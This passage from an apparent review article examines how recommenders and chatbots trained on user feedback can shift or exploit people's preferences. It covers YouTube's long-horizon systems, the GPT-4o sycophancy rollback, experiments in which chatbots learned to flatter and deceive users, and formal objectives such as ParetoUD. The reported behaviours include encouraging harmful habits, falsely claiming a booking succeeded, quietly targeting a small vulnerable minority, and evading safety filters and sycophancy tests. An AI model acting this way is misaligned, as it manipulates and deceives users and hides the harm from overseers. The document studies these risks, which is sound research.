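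Real people may also respond in ways that the simulated users cannot. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their preferences from changing, and cites surveys in which users report choosing content strategically. Such users would be harder to steer and would also mislead the network, since skipping an appealing video to keep similar ones out of the feed looks the same as not wanting it.

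Another difficulty is deciding which preference shifts count as safe. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare the shifts under a recommender with those that would occur if people could see and consider all content. Nobody can collect data on such people, so they use a feed of random content as a substitute. But a random feed also influences its users. If 90% of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, 90% of the random feed will be too, and the users whose preferences are treated as natural may come to like gossip. Using either a random feed or a person's first recorded preferences as the standard is a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless changes.

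Preferences inferred from choices may be the wrong thing to protect. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that behavioural signals are a poor guide to people's second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. A person who watches videos until 2 a.m. and wishes they didn't would give the network consistent evidence that they like late-night videos, so the penalty would protect a habit they want to lose.

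### Long horizons in deployed recommenders

YouTube's engineers have published several accounts of reinforcement learning on the live platform. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a 2019 account the cleanest public case of a formal result from reinforcement learning in a production recommender. The system used REINFORCE to select candidates from a catalogue of about a million videos, and a separate model ranked them. The reward for each recommendation covered the following 4 to 10 hours, so training could credit a video with keeping someone watching all evening, but not with developing a taste that led to more viewing weeks later. The reported gains were all below 1% and came from tests of individual components, so they don't measure the effect of the longer time horizon.

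A second test did isolate the effect of the horizon. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a three-week experiment in which a small share of YouTube's users got a ranking based on predicted long-term engagement, counted up to a fixed number of days ahead that the paper does not disclose. Everyone else got the existing myopic ranking, which used a neural network with the same structure and inputs. The long-horizon ranking led to significantly more engagement throughout the experiment.

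Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a later system that YouTube launched on the page where people watch videos and then on its home page and Shorts. For each video, the system estimates the chance p that a user who looks at it will click, the chance a that they will leave the page instead, and the "lift" L. The lift is how much more future reward follows from a click than from leaving. It then ranks videos by

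L × p/(p + a).

Suppose video A has p = 0.3, a = 0.1 and L = 2, for a score of 1.5, and video B has p = 0.2, a = 0.2 and L = 4, for a score of 2. B goes first although people are less likely to click on it. Its score is the same whether its higher lift comes from suiting people so well that they return or from creating an appetite for more videos like it.

The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% over the previous hand-designed formula, and a better model of clicks added another 0.66%. The system learns from the past few days of user histories, so it can't credit a video with anything that happens much later. It also has only about 10,000 parameters, which probably makes it hard to learn a multi-phase strategy like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. But its inputs include demographics and video topics, so it could learn that a certain topic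 leads a certain group to watch more over the next few days.

The engineers compared versions in live tests that lasted on the order of weeks and launched the ones that did better. This selection adds an outer loop like the one in the unit tests, but it is presumably weak because there were so few versions to choose from.

Other companies have taken similar steps. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a system on a real short-video platform whose reward combines watch time, likes, shares and comments. The designers set the weights by studying how each relates to the time users later spend in the app. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) presents a method that optimises the return over a whole session and outperforms supervised methods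 on recorded data.

### Has anyone looked for it?

The published YouTube studies all report results on engagement or satisfaction, and none reports testing whether users' preferences changed. Engagement would rise whether the recommender learned users' preferences or changed them.

There also appears to be no published outside audit of whether a deployed recommender has learned to shift preferences. A related audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that users, when asked, did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for them, but this does not show that the algorithm had changed their preferences. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the wider evidence on such effects as mixed, partly because almost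 every paper defines them differently.

An audit would have to separate changes in users from changes in the data the system has about them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains why this is difficult, using a field experiment in which a platform temporarily promoted certain videos. People's responses to those videos can enter the recommender's training data, so their feeds may stay different after the promotion ends. Users may then keep watching different videos even if their tastes have not changed.

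The 2019 experiment with the two rankings had suitable comparison groups. A platform could run it again for several months, then offer both groups the same selection of videos and compare what they choose. If the long-horizon group's tastes had shifted towards those that produce the most watch time, that would be the first direct sign of user tampering outside a simulation.

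## Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Chatbots, like recommenders, can learn from the people who use them, and OpenAI has publicly described a case in which this went wrong. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

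### What went wrong with GPT-4o

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI gave more detail on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It refines its models by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

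The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user) and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a candid reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, while the flattering reply scores 0.4 higher on each of two new signals. If a developer adds one new signal with a weight of 0.2, leaving 0.8 for the primary signal, the candid reply still wins by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the developer adds both at that weight, leaving 0.6 for the primary signal, the flattering reply wins by 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.04, a problem that testing either new signal alone would not reveal.

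OpenAI therefore only partly blames the ratings. It says they can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift, but it has not published a measurement of how much each change contributed. It also says memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

Later research on other models is consistent with this remark about memory. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US students, then asked five models for personal advice with and without context from those conversations. A memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Nobody had trained these models on the students' ratings, so a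 chatbot can become more agreeable towards a particular user without retraining.

### Why the tests missed it

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the offline tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed these impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

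The A/B test was not an independent check, because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kinds of approval that the new signal had rewarded during training. If flattery raises ratings, it improves a model's results in both training and the test. The hospital in the radiotherapy example had a similar problem when it judged a harmful model by its AUC.

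By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

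In this episode, the loop ran at most once. Ratings of earlier versions helped to train a new one, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Researchers have used simulated users to study what happens when the loop repeats many times.

### Repeated training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training. They repeated four steps:

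1. The current chatbot talks to simulated users, each with a different opening message and often a short personal history.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The program labels the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. A training method called KTO makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

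KTO suits thumbs ratings because it needs only individual replies labeled good or bad. Many other methods need pairs of replies to the same prompt, which thumbs ratings don't provide.

Unlike the lender's repeated retraining, training on ratings can reward a chatbot for steering users, because each rating reflects the reply's effect on the user who gives it. Training therefore favours replies that raise the rating, whether they help or mislead the user.

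Williams and colleagues tested four situations, with about 128,000 different starting points in total. In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user gave gameable feedback, meaning ratings that the chatbot could raise by harming or misleading the user:

| Situation | What the user brings | Chatbot replies per conversation | What training produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | 1 | Encouragement of the habit |
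| Booking assistance | A request for a booking, which fails because of an error the user cannot see | 2 | False claims of success, or attempts to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking | 2 | Advice that leaves out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinion | 1 | Strong agreement, even with extreme views |

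In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking about selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and suggests how to avoid getting caught.

The original chatbot rarely behaved badly, except in some of the action-advice conversations and by agreeing too much about politics, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because KTO finds new behaviour only by sampling replies at random from the current model. A plausible explanation is that small differences accumulate, because if a slightly more indulgent reply gets a slightly better rating, the next round starts from a slightly more indulgent chatbot.

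None of this required long-term planning. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and one turn is enough for a reply to influence the person who then rates it. In most of the earlier unit tests, influence increased reward only on a later step. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective as methods improve.

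The result also held for three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The problem is therefore not limited to one small model, though commercial chatbots can be much larger.

### Targeting a small minority

Most people who ask for help with gambling would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of them gave gameable feedback, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and to give the others appropriate advice.

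To see why such a small group can matter, suppose a gameable user rates encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 7. Encouraging everyone instead of giving honest advice would lower the average rating by almost 5 points. But a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can encourage only the gameable users, which raises their ratings by 4 points and leaves the other ratings unchanged. The overall average rises by only 0.08 points, so an operator monitoring it might not notice.

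In the main experiment, the chatbot could identify gameable users from notes about their character, which described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Such a clear cue seems unrealistic, so the researchers tried others, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have prompted the original model to take extra care.

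In another version, both groups had identical opening messages, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. With the ratings in the example above, encouragement raises the expected rating when the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. A chatbot with imperfect information would therefore encourage some users who aren't gameable and miss some who are, and it would target fewer people if gameable users were rarer.

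### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful behaviour by adding examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets to every round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples contain little that resembles the targeted conversations, so a chatbot may be able to learn safe behaviour from them and still behave harmfully in those conversations.

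Another remedy is to have a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter model often missed this, even though it was shown the failed booking and told to treat hiding errors as deception.

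Filtering failed for a different reason in the therapy and political conversations. The filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but training on the remaining borderline ones still produced a harmful chatbot. A filter that judges each conversation separately can miss a tendency that the conversations share.

Standard tests also failed to reveal the problem. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user says they like it. The trained chatbots mostly scored about the same as the original, with no difference when only 2% of users had been gameable. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the harmful therapy advice largely in place. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the training distribution, which only the developer can do.

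The researchers also asked one of the chatbots to write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training had included no written reasoning. The written reasoning is therefore an unreliable warning of harmful advice, although the researchers judged these samples by eye and used an unusually forceful prompt to get them.

### How far the simulation applies

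The most serious objection is that language models simulated the users, so no real people gave ratings. Some of the rewards were also unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and in the action-advice task, users who took up a harmful activity always had a good experience, which improved their later ratings. The labels were cleaner than real ones because the program ranked every conversation, while most real conversations are never rated.

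Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how common it is. Testing this on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also argue that the simulated users need to resemble only a small minority of real ones, since the chatbot targeted a group that made up only 2% of users. They cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who evaluate them. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them individually.

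The argument about minorities is convincing, but it has limits. The 2% were a share of people discussing harmful habits, not of all users, and they consistently rewarded encouragement. If real users like them rate erratically or rarely, the training signal could be much weaker. The researchers also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things come from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This may be a sign that such training contributes to the behavior, but companion chatbots may simply attract more vulnerable users.

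### What real users reward

Ratings of real conversations provide some support. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their judgement. For every type of disempowerment in the study, conversations where this potential was moderate or severe received an above-average share of positive ratings. This correlation doesn't prove that the disempowering replies caused the better ratings, because people who rely heavily on a chatbot may also rate more generously.

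In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions, using a reward model trained on real users' reactions to predict which replies would receive them. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version. The chatbot sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily, and replied "Bye!" when a user typed gibberish. Users often give a love reaction at the end of a good conversation, when farewells are also common. Saying goodbye presumably does little to make people love a conversation, so the chatbot was exploiting a flaw in the reward model rather than a weakness in its users.

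*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether people prefer flattery, because it assigned flattery at random. In one of its three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their life with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half got a version told to treat their actions as justified, and half got one told to treat them as unjustified.

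Compared with the second group, people who talked to the flattering version rated its replies about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, a 9% increase. They trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also about one point more convinced that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, gave similar results. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

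The study compared the flattering chatbot with one that actively disapproved, not with a neutral one, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism. Training on ratings would still favour the approving reply over the critical one, but a tactful reply that mentions the other person's point of view might be rated as highly as flattery.

The article also reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. For general requests for advice, the human rate was 39%, so a relative increase of 49% would give 58%. The paper's preprint, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) under the same title, lists the rates for each model, and they average 87%. That is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The 49 seems to be an average of this gap and the results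 from two other sets of prompts, 51% and 47%.

These rates leave out replies that took no explicit position, which were the majority for both people and models. With those replies included, 12% of human replies explicitly endorsed the user's actions, compared with 11% to 40% for the models. Most models still endorsed users much more than people did, but two of the smaller ones did not.

### Exploiting users or changing them

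Cheng and colleagues found that flattery can both please people and change their judgement, but training could reward flattery for pleasing people without rewarding it for changing their judgement. Williams and colleagues call their chatbots' behaviour "feedback gaming" and would reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in people's preferences or values.

The experiments could not have rewarded such changes. Each simulated user took part in only one conversation, so a lasting effect on a user could not improve a later rating. In the booking task, users want the same flight throughout and are misinformed about whether they have it. In the therapy-talk task, they already want permission to continue a habit. The action-advice task comes closer to changing the user, because the chatbot makes a harmful choice more likely, but this effect counts in training only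 until the conversation ends.

Cheng and colleagues found changes in real people, but they measured them immediately afterwards and did not train a chatbot on the ratings. Nobody has yet shown a chatbot getting better ratings because earlier conversations had changed what its users wanted. The learner did gain this way in the user-tampering simulations of recommenders.

The difference affects which remedies work. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users eventually discover the harm, as they would if they arrived at the airport without a ticket. It would help less if a year of flattery had taught users to want more of it, because they would then be satisfied with the flattering chatbot.

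### Users who choose which chatbot to rate

Ratings can also change because the mix of users changes, for instance if users who dislike flattery leave. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) study a political version of this covariate shift in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. People choose a chatbot that suits their politics, their ratings train it, and its new answers affect who chooses it next.

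An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans provides evidence that people sort themselves this way. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers. Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

To test the effect of the ratings, Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of each language model they studied. They trained one on simulated feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on the reverse, using real survey answers to decide what each group would prefer. They asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties strongly disagree. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs for each model, the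 copy trained mostly on Democrats' feedback gave answers that Democrats favoured more, on average.

These percentages depend heavily on the intensity of training. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions for Qwen and Mistral. The audiences were also, by design, far more divided than those of real chatbots.

They then simulated the whole loop with 5,000 users and four chatbots. Each user has a fixed political position x between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and each chatbot has a position z. A chatbot's appeal to a user is −α|x − z|, so a larger α means that people care more about political fit. After each round, the chatbot moves according to

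z_{t+1} = z_t + η(f − z_t) − λz_t,

where f is the average feedback from its current users, η is how strongly it responds to them, and λ is how strongly regularisation pulls it back to the centre.

A simpler case with two chatbots shows when they drift apart. Let their positions be z and −z, with half of the users at 0.4 and half at −0.4. When z is small, the average position of the right-hand chatbot's audience is about 0.4αz. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the chatbots by

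1 + η(0.4α − 1) − λ.

With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, as in the main simulation, the distance between the chatbots grows if α is above 3. At α = 4, it grows by 2% per round at first, and the chatbots eventually settle near 0.26 and −0.26. At α = 2, it shrinks by 2% per round until the chatbots are practically the same. As with the lender, the outcome depends on whether the response is above or below a threshold, but here retraining settles in both cases.

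In the full simulation, which used α = 4, small initial differences between the chatbots grew and lasted. A chatbot that started slightly to the left nearly always stayed on the left. These differences largely disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned the feedback among the chatbots, which confirms that the differences came from each chatbot learning from its own audience.

Real users may or may not be above the threshold. When the human experiment paid participants for accuracy, the parties' choices differed by 20 percentage points. This implies an α of about 4 if people perceive a small political difference between the chatbots, but about 2 if they perceive one twice as large. The experiment did not measure how large a difference they perceived. Törnberg and colleagues therefore describe fragmentation as possible but not inevitable. They also have not tested whether users would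 notice the differences that their training produced and choose chatbots based on them.

Providers could weaken the loop by pooling feedback. In a small test with one run per setting, two copies of a model differed on 32% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 17% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and 4% when all of it did. But a company can pool only the feedback it has, so if Democrats and Republicans use chatbots from different companies, the companies would have to share data or agree on a common standard. Someone would have to decide whose preferences that standard represents.

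The users in this simulation never change their politics, unlike those in the image-generator experiments, whose preferences moved towards the model's output. The chatbots' ratings diverge only because different people give them. A single chatbot can also give different people different answers. When Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B on feedback labelled with each user's party, it gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the new questions. Comparing companies' chatbots would not detect this division, because it would be within each chatbot.

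## Choosing an objective when the system can change what people want

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and four co-authors ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve when its own actions can change them. In their opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. If the assistant's training rewards Alice's future satisfaction, it may also learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy without them.

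### A decision problem with changing preferences

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Carroll and his co-authors define a decision problem in which the score also depends on the person's cognitive state c, meaning anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods:

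R_c(s, a, s′).

The system's actions can change both the situation and c, so a person can score the same action differently before and after c changes.

A system influences someone if the probabilities of their future cognitive states differ from what they would have been had the system done nothing (their "natural preference evolution"). An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores highest on it influences the person. This definition includes changes that are only side effects.

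### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original views if the system stops. His two cognitive states score the system's actions as follows:

| Bob's state | Score for showing conspiracy theories | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
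| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The original Bob never wants to be shown this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once converted, he always wants to be shown it, even if he loses his new beliefs, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

One objective, called real-time reward, scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories both times earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, showing them every time earns 100, while doing nothing earns 30. So with three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob, even though he objects at the start.

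Real-time reward adds up scores from different versions of a person, which makes sense only if a point means the same to each of them. A defender could argue that −100 is too mild if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, and that his score for the first exposure should be low enough to outweigh everything he would enjoy later. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep offsetting each other's changes forever.

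Adding these scores can favour a policy that every version of the person opposes. Suppose someone originally gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence, but after being influenced gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

Counting only the original person's judgement may seem obviously right for Bob, but it is less clearly right for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes when tired but wants once she is energetic. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might accept a nudge for Diana. The same numbers can describe both cases, so no rule that uses only the numbers can treat them differently.

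### Keeping the original preferences

A designer could instead score every step by the person's initial preferences. This protects the original Bob, since the system now loses 100 points for every exposure. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later happened to stop believing them, the system would score more by converting him again.

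Reward lock-in occurs when a system trained to satisfy a user's initial preferences keeps those preferences from changing. A therapy chatbot could cause it by learning what a user wants at the start and then training on long simulated conversations. If the user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Learning his preferences again later might not help, because the chatbot may have kept them the same.

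A system that ignores all later preferences can still have an incentive to change them, as a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. He will hate being a poet once he becomes one, but an assistant that ignores his later preferences still has an incentive to motivate him.

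By Derek's initial preferences, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one. This changes his preferences, and by his new standards he scores −10 at every step. The objective doesn't reward the system for changing his preferences, but the change comes with the life he wanted. The objective therefore still gives the system an incentive to influence him, even if one could argue that helping Derek may be justified because people are entitled to pursue ambitions that make them unhappy.

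### Longer and shorter horizons

Researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon prevents unwanted influence. Krueger and colleagues favoured myopic learners, although some of those they tested failed the unit tests. But engineers at YouTube explored longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* explains how both groups could be right about different kinds of influence.

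A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step episodes cannot learn to do it. A longer horizon also leaves more time to make up an initial loss. Converting Bob earns 110 points fewer than doing nothing at the first step and 90 more at each later one, so it takes two later steps to reach a higher total.

Carroll and his co-authors prove a general version of this for real-time reward. The theorem covers problems with finitely many situations and no chance events, where a system can permanently change a person from one set of preferences to another. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged person, every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough. This is because the reward lost in making the change is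 fixed, while the gain keeps growing with the number of steps.

By contrast, a longer horizon can discourage clickbait. Suppose a trusting user gives clickbait a score of 3 and an ordinary article a score of 2. After seeing clickbait, the user is disillusioned and scores an ordinary article 1 and more clickbait 0. With a horizon of one step, clickbait wins by 3 to 2. Over two steps, starting with clickbait yields at most 3 + 1 = 4, while showing an article and then clickbait yields 2 + 3 = 5. Clickbait is now the better choice only at the last step, when there is no future trust to lose. A system that looks at least two steps ahead and replans after every step never reaches that last step, so it keeps showing articles.

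Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore give the system a reason to make users addicted, and shortening it again would bring back the clickbait. There may also be no horizon beyond which influence is always best or never best. In one contrived case, influence yields a reward of 1 at every step, while leaving the person alone can yield 0.5, then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence then gives the higher total only when the number of steps is odd.

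It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. A recommender may choose one item at a time but rank items by a long-term measure, such as predicted watch time for the whole session. Retraining it on the results can gradually produce the same policy as reinforcement learning with a long horizon.

Suppose a recommender ranks items by Bob's predicted total score over three steps, and at first shows conspiracy theories only in rare tests. For someone who is already a conspiracy theorist, showing the theories once and then stopping gives a total of 100 − 100 + 10 = 10, while withholding them gives −80. The next version therefore shows the theories to conspiracy theorists. With that version in place, showing them to Bob, who is not yet a conspiracy theorist, gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for not showing them. After another round of retraining, the recommender turns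 Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

The argument that such retraining reaches the long-horizon optimum holds only if predictions are accurate and nothing outside the system changes the environment. Real platforms don't fully meet either condition, and they also filter and rearrange the results. Still, the longest period over which a recommender is trained to predict outcomes is probably a better guide to how far ahead it optimizes than the number of items it chooses at once.

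### Eight objectives compared

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and his co-authors compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts. They list similar existing practices for six of them and propose the other two themselves.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong | Similar practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to please | Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement |
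| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections | Training chatbots on ratings given after the fact |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in old preferences, and can still change people | Learning a user's preferences once, then training on long conversations |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Cannot credit improvements on that natural course, and can still change people | Penalties on estimated preference shifts; path-specific objectives |
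| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Often allows only inaction | None listed |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do | Most deployed recommenders; training chatbots one reply at a time |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Somebody must choose it, and it can still change people | Correcting people's choices for cognitive biases |
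| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction | None listed |

The matches with existing practices are loose. Chatbot training appears twice because its classification depends on what counts as a step. If each word or part of a word is a step, training resembles final reward, because the rater judges the reply after reading all of it. If each reply is a step, training resembles myopic reward, because it counts only the next step's reward. Training a chatbot to maximise thumbs-up ratings over a whole conversation would be closer to real-time reward if users rated every reply, and to final reward if they rated only the whole conversation.

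Privileged reward also covers Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can observe a person in that state, so a designer would have to guess what that person would want.

The best policies under the eight objectives do the following in the three cases:

| Objective | Converts Bob | Makes Derek a poet | Shows clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
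| Real-time reward | Yes | No | Only at the last step |
| Final reward | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No |
| Initial reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural-shifts reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Privileged reward (original preferences) | No | Yes | Yes |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No |

Under final reward, the system stops encouraging Derek just before the end. His ambition then returns, so he gives a high score to all the time he spent as an unhappy poet. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid influence in all three cases, and they do so by always choosing the default action, which also leaves Diana on the couch.

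### Giving every version of the person a veto

ParetoUD combines two requirements. The first, unambiguous desirability, is that every version of the person must find the system's policy at least as good as inaction. If π is the policy and EU_c(π) is its expected total score by the standards of cognitive state c, then

EU_c(π) ≥ EU_c(inaction)

for every c that the person could come to have. The second requirement, Pareto efficiency, applies among the policies that pass this test. The system must choose one that cannot be replaced by another that is better for some version of the person and worse for none.

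ParetoUD allows some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would each prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career. ParetoUD doesn't determine which, and applying it doesn't require comparing the cook's points with the teacher's.

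The first requirement extends a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2022 for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's decisions. Under his test, people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. An earlier test by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein required only that people judge themselves better off afterwards, so Bob would pass it as a contented conspiracy theorist.

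For Bob, however, ParetoUD permits only inaction. Any exposure makes the outcome worse by his original standards, so the original Bob vetoes it. The same happens with the tired Diana. Each additional version of a person can only shorten the list of permitted policies, and someone who uses a system for years could have a great many versions. Carroll and his co-authors suggest that if no helpful action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system. That seems reasonable for a conspiracy feed but less reasonable for a personal trainer.

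The result also depends on what counts as inaction. A feed has to show something, and in the clickbait example the researchers treat ordinary news as the default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, the trusting user, who gives clickbait the higher score, would veto a switch to news, and the veto would protect the practice it was supposed to prevent.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. Their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is too strong. Inaction always meets the first requirement, but it fails the second in Taylor's case, where both careers are better for everyone. Their practical objection still holds, because real choices are seldom as one-sided as Taylor's.

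### Leaving preferences out of the credit

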